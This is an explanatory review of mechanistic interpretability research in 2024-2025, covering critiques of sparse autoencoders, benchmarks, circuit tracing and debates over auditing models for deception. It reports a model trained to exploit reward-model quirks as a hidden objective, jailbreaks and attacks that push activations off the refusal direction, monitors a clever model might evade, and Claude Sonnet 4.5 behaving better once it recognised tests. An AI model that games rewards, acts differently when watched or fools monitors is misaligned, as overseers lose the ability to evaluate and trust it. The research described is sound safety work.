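A small example illustrates the complaint about sparsity. Suppose a model has one feature for "starts with S" and another for "snake", with perpendicular directions of length 1, and both have the value 1 on the word "snake". If a dictionary has an entry for each feature, the penalty on "snake" is 1 + 1 = 2, times the penalty's strength. If the "snake" entry instead points halfway between the two directions and activates at √2, or about 1.41, the reconstruction is still perfect and the penalty is 29% lower, but the "starts with S" entry no longer activates on "snake". Researchers call this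 absorption. It doesn't matter much for spelling, but an auditor could rely on an entry that seems to mean "deception" without knowing that it doesn't activate on one of the most common kinds.

Some of these complaints were already familiar from the SAE papers, but who signed them matters more. The authors include Joshua Batson and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, Joseph Bloom, who began SAELens, and Nanda and Arthur Conmy of the DeepMind team that had just released Gemma Scope. They have spent years working on the method, so their agreement that it has eight substantial defects is better evidence than the same list from an outsider.

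The authors also reported broad agreement that decomposing networks correctly was still a central problem, and that the theory of superposition was not enough on its own to solve it. They still had no satisfactory definition of a feature, five years after *Zoom In*.

### What the work is for

The authors want to use interpretability to monitor, control, improve and learn from models, and to predict their behaviour. These purposes require very different amounts of understanding. Monitoring for one kind of misbehaviour might require a rough description of a few components, whereas proving mathematically that a model will never misbehave would require a description of nearly all of it. Researchers had so far managed, with great difficulty, to prove bounds on the accuracy of a one-layer transformer doing an artificial task.

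Work on controlling models had produced the most results. Adding a steering vector changes a model's behaviour moderately well. Researchers had also found a single direction that chat models need to refuse harmful requests, and others then attacked these models by searching for prompts that push the activations away from that direction. Editing activations to make a model forget dangerous knowledge had worked less well and didn't yet compete with other methods.

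The authors come closest to recommending one application when they discuss auditing for unsafe "cognition", meaning internal signs of things like deception or deliberately failing a test. They argue from comparative advantage, since most of machine learning is already about changing what models do, but hardly anyone outside interpretability tries to understand how they do it. They also think a crude version is feasible now. It is hard to tell a feature that recognises deception from a mechanism that causes it, but a tool that flags both would still catch the mechanism. That is a sensible argument for doing auditing before unlearning, but it would be a weak argument for interpretability as a whole, because an approach isn't the best way to keep a model safe just because nobody else is attempting it.

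The authors hope that interpretability could help companies carry out the evaluations and incident reporting required by the EU's AI Act, or help people get an explanation when a computer makes a decision about them. They also warn against false claims of progress, citing the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which told a UK House of Lords committee in 2023 that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes. They add that companies, which employ many of the field's researchers (and several of the authors), publish selectively and often have a financial interest in the results.

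### Four problems a reader could start on

**Does a circuit explain individual cases?** Researchers usually judge a circuit by its average score over many prompts. A common measure is

faithfulness = (*m*_circuit − *m*_off) / (*m*_model − *m*_off)

where *m* is how strongly the model prefers the right answer, measured with only the circuit working, with everything switched off, and with the whole model working. Suppose the model prefers the right name by 4 points on each of two prompts, and by 0 with everything off. If the circuit alone gives 1 point on the first prompt and 7 on the second, its average is 4 and its faithfulness is a perfect 100%. On the individual prompts it is 25% and 175%, so the circuit explains neither. Sharkey and colleagues cite work by Miller and colleagues that found large variation of this kind. The same work found that the score depends on how researchers switch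 components off.

A newcomer could take a published circuit, such as the one for "Mary", and compute the score prompt by prompt. They could then repeat this with activations set to zero, set to their average and copied from another prompt. If the lowest-scoring prompts have something in common, the circuit is probably missing a part that handles it.

Researchers can test interpretability tools on networks where they already know the right answer. They can compile a short program directly into a network's weights, so that they fully understand the network. They can also train an ordinary network to follow a chosen plan. Suppose the task is to add three numbers, and the plan is to add the first two and then the third. The researchers pick some neurons to hold the first sum. During training, they give the network 1, 2, 3 but replace those neurons' activations with the ones from a run on 4, 5,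 6. The right answer is now 9 + 3 = 12, and training continues until the network gives it reliably. The researchers can then run an SAE or a circuit-finding tool on the network and check whether it finds the first sum.

A tool may do well on small planted programs and badly on a real language model, so the authors also want the field to agree on a few standard models to study in depth, as biologists did with fruit flies. Ideally, these models would be cheap and open, with public training data and several copies trained from different random starts.

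**Why do probes fail on new data?** A linear probe trained on vectors with 2,048 entries can perfectly separate up to 2,049 examples in general position, however they are labelled. A probe trained on 300 sentences can therefore score 100% on them without having found a pattern that holds for other sentences. Researchers constrain probes to prevent this, typically by penalising large weights, but the authors say nobody knows which constraints make a probe work on unfamiliar data.

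This needs little equipment. One could train probes for subject number on short sentences, using a range of penalties, then choose the one that does best on sentences with an extra clause and test it on questions or another language. The last step is to intervene on the direction the probe found to check whether the model uses it.

**Can a monitor notice that a model is acting for an unusual reason?** This is mechanistic anomaly detection. Its attraction is that nobody has to describe the reason. A simple first attempt would use a small model with a planted backdoor, which behaves normally until a trigger word appears. The researcher records activations *a* on trusted inputs, computes their mean *μ* and covariance matrix *Σ*, and gives each new input the score

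(*a* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*a* − *μ*)

The score is high when the activations are far from the mean in directions that normally vary little. It may well detect the trigger, but it will also be high when a user asks an innocent question about a rare topic, such as medieval plumbing, because rare topics also produce rare activations. To separate the two cases, a monitor has to identify which mechanisms are running, and current dictionaries only identify which features are active. The authors therefore say that progress here depends on better decomposition.

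### How far the authors rank anything

*Open Problems* hardly ranks its problems. Nanda had graded problems by difficulty, and Sharkey had given each objective in *Sparsify* a start and finish date. *Open Problems* does neither, and it gives no estimate of how many people a problem needs or when to give up on it. Readers have to infer priorities from the page counts and from phrases like "one of the most significant open questions". The dependencies between problems help a little. Many of the applications depend on a better way to decompose networks, so a reader who accepted everything in the paper would probably start there.

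The consensus breaks down most visibly over the usefulness of interpretability methods. The authors insist on comparing them with other methods in every safety application, and warn that omitting the comparison can mislead people working on critical problems. But they add that an interpretability method needn't always outperform the alternatives, since one that performs comparably might soon improve. They also expect the fastest progress if the field pursues science and engineering together. These positions are reasonable, but they give little help to a research manager with six people and one year. The paper doesn't show how many authors held each view. It notes only that people debate whether it is a problem that larger dictionaries split features into narrower ones.

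The unranked list was still useful. Funders and students could see which difficulties concerned researchers across camps and which concerned only one camp. Readers also couldn't dismiss the list as one team's opinion.

### What changed by September

Sharkey and colleagues were less confident in the journal version than in the preprint, though they left the abstract unchanged. They added a warning that the field may never completely reverse-engineer large networks. Even if researchers divide a network correctly, the parts may be too complex or too numerous to be useful. Similar worries have led some neuroscientists to study how brains learn rather than the mechanisms that learning produces. The conclusion now qualifies the field's ambitious goals with "if they can be achieved".

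The new version also urges researchers to explore very different ways of taking networks apart, including decomposing their weights. Sharkey and two other authors had published work on decomposing weights, so they had a stake in the advice, though it follows from the complaint that dictionaries describe activations rather than mechanisms. The more routine additions are a table of the main methods, a longer discussion of techniques for tracing an output back to its causes, and a note that Anthropic's circuit-tracing work, published after the preprint, had made progress on representations spread across layers.

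TMLR keeps nearly all its submissions public on the website OpenReview, including rejected ones. This makes a paper's history easier to follow, but the published paper still doesn't change as new evidence appears. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, a 2026 call to the field, proposes a shared platform where researchers would post critiques, failed replications and partial results at any time, and where authors could keep revising their work. Experts would turn the practices that worked into guidelines. Such a platform would suit a list of open problems well, since someone may solve a problem, or show that it was misconceived, the month after the list is published.

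### A map arranged by task

*Open Problems* explains what is wrong with SAEs, but a student who read it might still not know how to train one. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) wrote *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* for students who need that practical instruction. The five authors, mostly at American universities, first posted the review in July 2024 and were still revising it in October 2025. By then they could compare it with *Open Problems*, which they said covered findings, applications and future research but did not explain the techniques in detail.

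They organise their "Beginner's Roadmap" around the three subjects of *Zoom In*: features, circuits and universality. For each, they give a workflow that starts with a research question and leads to a choice of method. Under features, for example, the choice depends on whether the reader already has a property in mind. Someone who wants to know whether a model represents subject number has a targeted question and can train a probe. Someone who wants to know what a certain layer represents has an open-ended question and might train an SAE, then look for patterns in the features it finds. Worked cases show how earlier researchers went through the same steps.

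This roadmap is much easier to act on, but it is less rigorous. Rai and colleagues define a feature as a human-interpretable property of the input that the model encodes in its activations. A beginner can start work with that definition, but it excludes the unfamiliar concepts that Sharkey and colleagues see as the reason to reverse-engineer networks. The roadmap also takes the existing tasks as given, so a reader who follows it carefully will produce a competent study of a feature or a circuit without having to ask whether the field needs another such study.

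### What the funders asked for

Open Philanthropy opened a request for technical safety research on 6 February 2025, ten days after the *Open Problems* preprint, and planned to spend about $40 million. Its 21 research areas included monitoring activations, finding feature representations, toy models for interpretability and interpretability benchmarks. All of these have close counterparts in *Open Problems*, but the funder must have drafted them before the preprint came out, so the paper can't have influenced them much. Both documents probably came out of the same conversations. The shorter, more separate topics were a real change from 2021, when Open Philanthropy set its interpretability applicants the goal of reverse-engineering one whole network.

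In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched the Alignment Project with more than £15 million in funding and backers that included Schmidt Sciences. It invited proposals on interpretability, complexity theory, game theory, learning theory and several other subjects that might help keep AI systems under control. Interpretability researchers who applied therefore competed with people who had entirely different plans for the same problem. Sharkey and colleagues had recommended comparing interpretability with such alternatives but hadn't tried to do so.

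## 2025: comparisons with simple methods, and the dispute over what to promise

In January 2025, the same month that Sharkey and colleagues posted their preprint, researchers began making the comparisons it recommended. A baseline is a simple existing method that a new one ought to beat. For SAEs, the baselines included a probe, a steering vector computed from labelled examples, and a request to the model in plain English.

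### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested about a dozen methods on two tasks, detecting a concept in text and making a model mention it. They used two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and for each layer took 500 concepts from the automatically generated labels of Gemma Scope's SAE features. Methods that needed training got 144 examples per concept, half of which contained it. To make detection harder, they included test examples that used a related word in a different sense. For example, a detector for rivers might have to ignore "bank" when it means a lender.

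They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a method scores a random example containing the concept higher than a random one without it. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

For steering, the model answered ordinary instructions while the researchers pushed its activations towards the concept. A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean:

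score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer marked 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but one marked 2, 2 and 0 scores 0, so a method gets no credit for fluent text that ignores the instruction.

| Method | Detection (0.5–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
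| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE entry with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE entry chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

The SAEs' average steering score of 0.165 means that at least 83% of their answers got a zero on at least one criterion, since any answer without a zero scores at least 1. Subtracting one average from another takes seconds and did better than SAEs on both tasks.

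The probe's row is the oddest, because the probe was nearly the best detector but one of the worst steering methods, behind even the SAEs. Evidently, a direction that reveals whether a concept is present doesn't necessarily control it, so a team has to test a tool on the task it will be used for.

The detection test had a weakness: counting words did almost as well as the best methods that used the model's internals, so many of the concepts must have been easy to spot from vocabulary alone. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the automatic labels tended to describe individual words and miss more abstract ideas, which accounts for some of the SAEs' poor performance. When they used the training examples to choose better SAE features, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering didn't improve.

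In a later paper, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) attributed more of the poor results to the labels. They labelled SAE entries using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their own posts. If an entry fired often on posts tagged "baseball" and seldom on others, they labelled it "baseball". On several of the sites, entries labelled this way steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting.

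But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between entries and tags. Their result means that a good SAE entry with an accurate label can steer a model well, and that AxBench had underrated such entries. The dictionary may still lack a good entry for the particular concept someone needs. Jørgensen and Hansen also considered prompting a slightly unfair comparison, since developers train chat models to follow prompts. They described steering with features as controlled damage to the model. Prompting is the obvious choice for a company that only wants its chatbot to mention a topic such as baseball.

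### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published the result that most changed its own priorities. The team had released Gemma Scope less than a year earlier, and wanted to know whether SAEs were useful for a task that could be described without mentioning interpretability. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., 2025) tested them on recognising when a user wants help with something harmful, even if the user disguises the request.

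They expected SAEs to have an advantage here. If a few SAE entries stood for things like danger and violence, a probe restricted to those entries should be less likely than an ordinary linear probe to fit accidental patterns, and should work better on new kinds of prompt.

They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. Some of the harmful prompts came with a jailbreak, text meant to get round a model's safety training. The training set used four jailbreaks and the test set used two others. The prompts also included harmless ones that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capital letters.

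The ordinary linear probe got an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on the new ones. A single SAE entry couldn't even fit the training data. With about 20 entries, the SAE probe did nearly as well as the linear probe on familiar prompts but clearly worse on the new ones, the reverse of the prediction. Further training of the SAEs on chat transcripts closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues then looked for the cause by training a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. This lowered AUROC by about 0.002 on familiar prompts, but on new prompts it lowered AUROC by 0.048 with the original SAEs and 0.039 with the retrained ones. So the SAEs were discarding information that mattered mainly on new prompts, and a researcher who checked only familiar ones would barely have noticed.

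Several explanations remain. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect SAE would do poorly. The SAE may have missed some of the relevant concepts. It may also have clean entries for the accidental patterns, so that a sparse probe picks those up just as easily. The team thought a mixture of these was likely, and was left unsure whether its original argument for SAEs had been right.

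SAEs did help in one way, by revealing a flaw in the data. One of the entries that best separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones responded to question marks, and only the harmless examples had contained questions. The researchers fixed this and some other formatting quirks before the main comparison. The fixes helped the linear probe too, so the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. However, another group that tested SAE probes on many datasets found similar flaws without SAEs, by reading the text on which a linear probe was most active.

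That group had repeatedly seen an advantage for SAEs, only for it to disappear when they found a stronger baseline. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they wrote that this was discouraging because they had wanted SAEs to win, which makes their negative result fairly convincing. Anthropic researchers, however, had found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting misuse of biology when they took each entry's highest activation anywhere in the prompt.

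Smith and colleagues said that their own experiment alone wouldn't have made them change direction. They were more worried that others had got poor results on steering, unlearning and other kinds of probing, while the clear successes mostly involved rather contrived tasks. They argued that if SAEs were a big advance, it shouldn't have been so hard to find a task they did best. The team stopped prioritising basic SAE research and guessed that the field had invested too much in it. It kept SAEs as a tool for exploring strange behaviour in models, and suggested that anyone still improving them should concentrate on known faults and worry less about reconstruction.

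### Benchmarks for SAEs and for the wider field

There was already good evidence for that last piece of advice. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them in eight ways. One test starts with a classifier that is meant to recognise people's professions but has also learned to use their gender. The researchers switch off a few SAE entries related to gender and check whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions. In another, they try to make a model answer that Paris is in Japan while still answering that Parisians speak French.

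How well an SAE reconstructed activations turned out to be a poor guide to how well it did on tests like these. The clearest case was the Matryoshka SAE, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. The smallest dictionary must reconstruct the activations by itself, so it has to keep general features, such as "starts with S", that other SAEs tend to break up. Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse at reconstruction than the best designs, but at typical levels of sparsity they came first on five of the eight measures.

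Larger dictionaries weren't always better either. When Karvonen and colleagues increased dictionary size from about 4,000 to 65,000 entries, reconstruction and automatic explanations improved, but most designs got worse at separating concepts. The usual graphs in 2024 would have shown only steady progress.

SAEBench mostly compares SAEs with each other, although it notes that other methods beat SAEs on several of its tasks. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares different kinds of interpretability method. It has one track for finding circuits and another for finding where a model stores a particular variable.

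A method for finding circuits can look good or bad depending on how large a circuit the researcher allows. MIB's circuit track therefore tests each method on circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. It measures each circuit's faithfulness and averages the distance from 100% over all sizes, so a perfect score is 0.

Random circuits in Llama 3.1 8B scored about 0.74. The best methods scored 0.01 on the task of predicting "Mary" and 0.18 on difficult science questions from school exams, which is much worse but still far better than chance. These methods use gradients to estimate how much each connection matters. Testing connections one at a time is slow and exact, but it wasn't always more accurate, perhaps because removing several connections together can have a different effect from removing each alone, as with the backup heads in GPT-2 Small. By this measure,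 the field had made real progress at finding circuits.

The results for variables were less kind to SAEs. One task concerns the carried 1 in addition, and the test goes like this:

1. Give the model 17 + 25. The units add up to 12, so there is a 1 to carry.
2. Give it 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry.
3. Take the part of the activations that supposedly holds the carry in the second sum, and copy it into the first.
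4. If the method has found the carry and nothing else, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42.

In Llama, this worked 54% of the time, averaged over layers, with directions trained to find the carry. It worked 47% of the time with a selection of the raw numbers in the activation vector, 38% with SAE entries, and 35% when the researchers copied the whole vector. These are weak results, and the model may not have a separate variable for the carry. But the ranking was similar on other tasks, and SAE entries were no better than raw numbers even though the researchers had used labelled data to choose the best entries.

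A competition later that year suggested that all these methods could be improved. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants did substantially better at finding variables when they trained non-linear methods, and better at finding circuits when they combined several methods. The assumption that features are directions may therefore have limited the first set of results.

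None of these tests adequately assesses the main argument for SAEs, that they can find features nobody thought to look for. A benchmark can score only concepts whose right answers are already known, which SAEBench lists as a limitation. To support the argument, though, researchers need examples of such discoveries and a way to rule out coincidence.

### Explanations of random networks

Coincidence is a serious problem, because explanations of a network that hasn't learned anything can score well on the usual measures. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with randomized weights. As a control, they used a trained model that received a new random vector each time a word appeared, which left no consistent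 pattern for an SAE to find.

Another language model wrote an explanation for each SAE entry. It then used the explanation to judge whether certain words in a set of passages had been marked correctly. The control scored close to chance. The explanations for random models often scored about as well as those for trained models.

A random network still turns the word "Tuesday" into much the same vector each time, so an SAE can learn an entry for it. "The word Tuesday" is then an accurate explanation of that entry, even though the network hasn't computed anything interesting. But Heap and colleagues found that in trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in random models they mostly stayed tied to one or a few.

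Anthropic tried a similar check on its one-layer model in 2023 and could tell the trained and shuffled versions apart. Heap and colleagues also saw a gap in their smallest models, but it narrowed in the larger ones, so Anthropic's reassuring result didn't hold there. They first called their paper "Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers", then changed the title to one about the problem with the scores. The later title is more accurate, because SAEs on trained models do seem to find more than single words, although a high average score isn't evidence that they do.

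In December 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues argued in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that the problems go well beyond SAEs. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while scanning its brain. Standard methods found "activity" because the neuroscientists had tested thousands of places in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux and colleagues point out that probes, SAEs, maps of which inputs matter and even causal experiments can all give plausible explanations of random networks.

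The same mistake is easy to make with a large dictionary. Suppose an auditor has ten examples of a model lying and ten of it telling the truth, and looks for an SAE entry that fires on all ten lies and none of the true statements. If each entry had an independent 50% chance of firing on each example, a given entry would have a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of matching perfectly, or about one in a million. In a dictionary with 34 million entries, the auditor should expect about 32 perfect matches that have nothing to do with lying. Real entries don't fire at random like this, but the auditor still needs to test any match on new examples.

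Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. The researcher states what kinds of explanation are possible, uses the network's behaviour to estimate which is right, reports how uncertain the estimate is, and tests it against a serious alternative. Sometimes two incompatible explanations fit the data equally well, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability. If Méloux and colleagues are right that this is common, a field that publishes one attractive explanation per behaviour will produce many false discoveries even if every experiment is done carefully.

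The proposal is good, but it asks for more than most interpretability researchers could supply in 2025, because there is no agreed list of possible explanations for a language model's behaviour. Running the same method on a random network is much easier and would be a sensible minimum.

### From Dallas to Austin

In the same month as DeepMind's negative results, Anthropic published its strongest argument for continuing. Two papers, *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, described a way to trace circuits through a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method uses a transcoder, a relative of the SAE, so the two companies reached opposite conclusions about much the same tool.

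The method works as follows:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reproduce the output of the MLPs in that layer and all later ones.
2. For one particular prompt, put the transcoder in place of the MLPs. Add an error term wherever its output differs from the real MLP's, so that the final answer is exactly the same.
3. Hold the attention patterns fixed at the values they had on this prompt. The features now affect each other in a simple, linear way.
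4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, by multiplying the earlier feature's activation by the weight between them.
5. Remove the features that hardly affect the answer, and group the rest by meaning.

The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of how the words in the prompt lead to the answer. One example asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that "Dallas" activates a feature for Texas, and "Texas" and "capital" together activate a feature for Austin. The model therefore works out the state before the city, though it also relies partly on a weaker direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

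The diagram alone is only a hypothesis, because it describes a replacement for part of the model. The researchers tested it by changing features in the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and added California features from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This is much stronger evidence than a plausible label, because the swap could easily have produced nonsense or left the answer unchanged.

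Anthropic's researchers openly reported considerable limits to the method. They got a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples came from those successes. Analyzing even a short prompt took hours of human work. Because the method fixes the attention patterns, the graph doesn't explain why the model attended where it did, which for some questions is the most interesting part. The error terms can also hide important steps. In tests on a smaller model, the best replacement model without error terms predicted the same next word as the original only about half the time.

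An attribution graph also covers just one prompt. The Dallas circuit is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku can reason in two steps, but it doesn't show how often the model does so. An auditor who wants to know whether a model ever plans to deceive people would need a way to generalize from single prompts, which attribution graphs don't yet provide.

### An audit with a planted goal

Anthropic also tested whether interpretability could help an auditor. In March 2025, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, reported an auditing game in which one team gives a model a hidden objective and other teams try to discover it.

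The hidden objective involved reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 quirks for reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the language model on documents describing these quirks, then trained it to exploit most of them. It also exploited five quirks that they had left out of the second stage. The model had therefore learned a general objective of doing whatever its training indicated reward models would score highly.

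Four teams then investigated without knowing any of this. Three could use the model's weights and its training data, and all three found the objective. Between them they used SAEs, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only chat with the model and did not find it.

Amodei counted this among the recent results that made him optimistic, and noted that some of the successful teams had used interpretability tools productively. The test was more realistic than most because the auditors didn't know what they were looking for. SAEs are supposed to be better than probes in that situation, and DeepMind's team cited this experiment when it explained why it wasn't abandoning SAEs altogether.

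But we can't tell from the game how much SAEs helped the three teams, because those teams had other advantages too. The training data helped enormously because it included the documents that taught the model about the quirks. If a model developed a bad goal by accident, its training data usually wouldn't contain such a clear description of that goal. Also, only one team lacked access to the weights and data, so some of the difference in results may have been due to skill or luck. A fairer test would give several teams the weights and data but let only half of them use interpretability tools.

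### Amodei's target for 2027

Amodei published "The Urgency of Interpretability" in April 2025, a month after these results. Its main safety argument, which Nanda had made in 2022, is that a deceptive model may behave just like an honest one. Amodei compared relying on behaviour to trying to identify terrorists by asking people if they are terrorists.

Amodei wanted something like an MRI scan for AI. Developers would examine a finished model for a wide range of problems, train it further to fix the ones they found, and scan it again. Anthropic's goal was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

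Besides setting the 2027 goal in the essay, Amodei bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI systems amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027, so reliable diagnosis would probably come some years after the systems that need it. He acknowledged this race between interpretability and AI capabilities and proposed ways to help interpretability win. He argued that more researchers should join the field, that governments should require companies to disclose their safety practices, and that export controls on chips could give democratic countries a lead of a year or two, part of which they could use for interpretability.

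Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's dictionaries covered only a small fraction of the billion or more features that even a small model might have, and that its researchers had traced only a few of what were probably millions of circuits. He was optimistic because progress had been fast. A year earlier, nobody could trace a circuit like the one for Dallas.

More fundamentally, it would be hard to tell whether Anthropic had met the target, because showing that a tool detects most of a model's problems requires knowing how many problems the model has. Auditing games offer a partial answer, since the people who plant the problems can count them, but a tool that finds planted problems may miss natural ones. In DeepMind's results, a linear probe had just recognised harmful requests almost perfectly, so some of what Amodei wanted from a scan might be available without a complete map of features,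 though the rest would depend on tools that were performing worse than simple baselines.

### Nanda's reply on reliability

In May, Nanda, who led the DeepMind team, responded to the hope for reliable detection in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025), written in a personal capacity. Nanda doubted that any current line of research, including interpretability, would produce a highly reliable way to check or monitor a superintelligent system.

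One reason is that it is hard to prove a negative, since auditors who find no circuit for deception may have missed it. Another reason, which applies to every method, is that it is hard to predict how a system much cleverer than its designers would evade their plans.

Nanda still thought interpretability was worth investing in, as one layer among several. An extra layer is less useful if it fails in the same cases as the others. If a monitor that reads a model's output and a probe on the model's activations each miss 10% of bad behaviour, together they miss 1% when their mistakes are independent, but still 10% when they miss exactly the same cases. Interpretability is attractive because it uses different evidence from a monitor that reads text, so its mistakes are more likely to be different. A clever adversary might still look for cases that fool both.

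In the comments on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, readers raised other uses for interpretability. One pointed out that people may need to convince others that they have found a deceptive AI, a separate task from finding it. Another suggested checking whether a model actually follows the reasoning it writes down. A third went further than Nanda and doubted that even a nearly perfect tool would be good news, because people would hand over parts of their oversight to it and fail in some new way.

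That last worry applies to any good safety tool, so it's a weak reason to prefer worse ones. The first worry is more useful. A company probably won't withdraw a profitable model because of one ambiguous SAE entry, but it might if investigators used the entry to find a pattern of behaviour that anyone could reproduce.

Nanda became more publicly pessimistic about the original ambition as the year went on. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, reported that Nanda thought the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability was probably dead and saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking. Nanda and Amodei could disagree about this even if they agreed about nearly every experiment, because Amodei was extrapolating from how fast the methods had improved, while Nanda was looking at what the methods still missed.

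### Hendrycks and Hiscott's case against the approach

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) published the harshest criticism of the year, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, ten days after Nanda's. They argued that years of effort had given no real insight into how AI behaves, and that a mistaken assumption was to blame. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, so the criticism came from inside the safety movement.

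In their view, it is a mistake to assume that people can understand a model by working upwards from its smallest parts. They compare models to other complex systems, such as the weather, whose behaviour scientists study at a higher level without following each molecule. A large model takes up about a terabyte, and there may be no explanation of it that is both accurate and short enough for a person to grasp. They prefer representation engineering, which starts from a concept such as honesty and looks for the overall pattern of activity that goes with it.

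The point about length is the strongest. Greenblatt had also raised it in 2023, and Amodei's essay doesn't really answer it. The usual reply is that other AI systems could read explanations that are too long for people, but people would then have to trust those systems.

The claim of no insight goes too far. The Dallas experiment gave a small insight into behaviour, and the California swap confirmed it. The favoured alternative hadn't done obviously better either. AxBench included a method from the original work on representation engineering, which Hendrycks co-authored. It scored 0.712 for detection and 0.127 for steering, about the same as the SAEs. The simple difference between averages, which also starts from a named concept, beat both, so working downwards from concepts isn't a bad idea, but it should be compared with the same baselines as other methods.

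Hendrycks and Hiscott also used DeepMind's announcement as evidence, but two versions of their essay describe it differently. According to the newsletter version, DeepMind was giving less priority to mechanistic interpretability. The version on the AI Frontiers website refers only to sparse autoencoders, which is correct. Smith and colleagues had listed three interpretability projects they meant to work on next, on how further training changes a model, on models with deliberately planted deception, and on models that reason at length before answering.

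## December 2025: Google DeepMind turns to near-term tasks, and the case for full understanding

When Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its SAE work in March 2025, it named its next projects but gave no general rule for choosing them. It published one that December in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks, explained how it now chooses and judges its work, and asked others to do the same. Four days later, Leo Gao of OpenAI published a defence of the goal the team had given up.

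### How the DeepMind team chooses a project

The team had hoped all along that understanding networks would help AGI go well, but in practice it had pursued understanding and left the benefits for later. It now starts from the benefits. A project with a clear aim goes through these steps:

1. Say how the work could help. For instance, developers need to be able to test whether future models are safe.
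2. Choose an intermediate goal, which the team calls a North Star. Here it might be to stop models from acting differently when they notice a test.
3. Find a proxy task, something measurable on a current model that stands in for that goal. The researchers could take a model that behaves better when it recognises a test, and try to remove the effect.
4. Try the cheapest methods first, including prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, probes and steering vectors.
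5. Develop a new method only if these fail, and compare it with them.

A proxy task is good enough if success on it would convince the researchers that they had come closer to the North Star. They have to keep checking that this holds as they work, because they can easily get better at the task without getting closer to the goal. For example, a lie detector that catches models only when they write something like "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss every serious deception.

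Researchers can also start from curiosity. They pick a setting that resembles future systems in some important way, explore it for a fixed time, and then look for a task or prediction that shows they have found something real. The DeepMind team aims to limit exploration to two weeks. It advises researchers who want to continue without such a result to extend the deadline once and then stop. The result also has to make sense to people outside interpretability. "This SAE entry seems to represent tests" is weaker evidence than "adding this vector makes the model blackmail people more often".

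In one student project, for example, students compared an ordinary language model with a version trained to reason at length, and found that the two differed mostly at the starts of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait". When they made the ordinary model write "Wait", it was decent at backtracking and correcting itself. They guessed that the extra training had mainly taught the model when to backtrack. To test this, they let the ordinary model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to decide when to backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's advantage.

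The DeepMind team doesn't recommend open-ended exploration of toy models, GPT-2 Small or "model organisms" (models that researchers have deliberately given a known flaw). These models are so artificial that a researcher may end up studying quirks that no future system will have. The team accepts that projects on them can be great, but wants a stronger reason for doing them. In his list three years earlier, Nanda had directed beginners to toy models and GPT-2 Small in particular.

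### Claude notices the test

The team's main example came from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and when it recognised one it took the most ethical action. This evaluation awareness made the tests useless for predicting its behaviour elsewhere.

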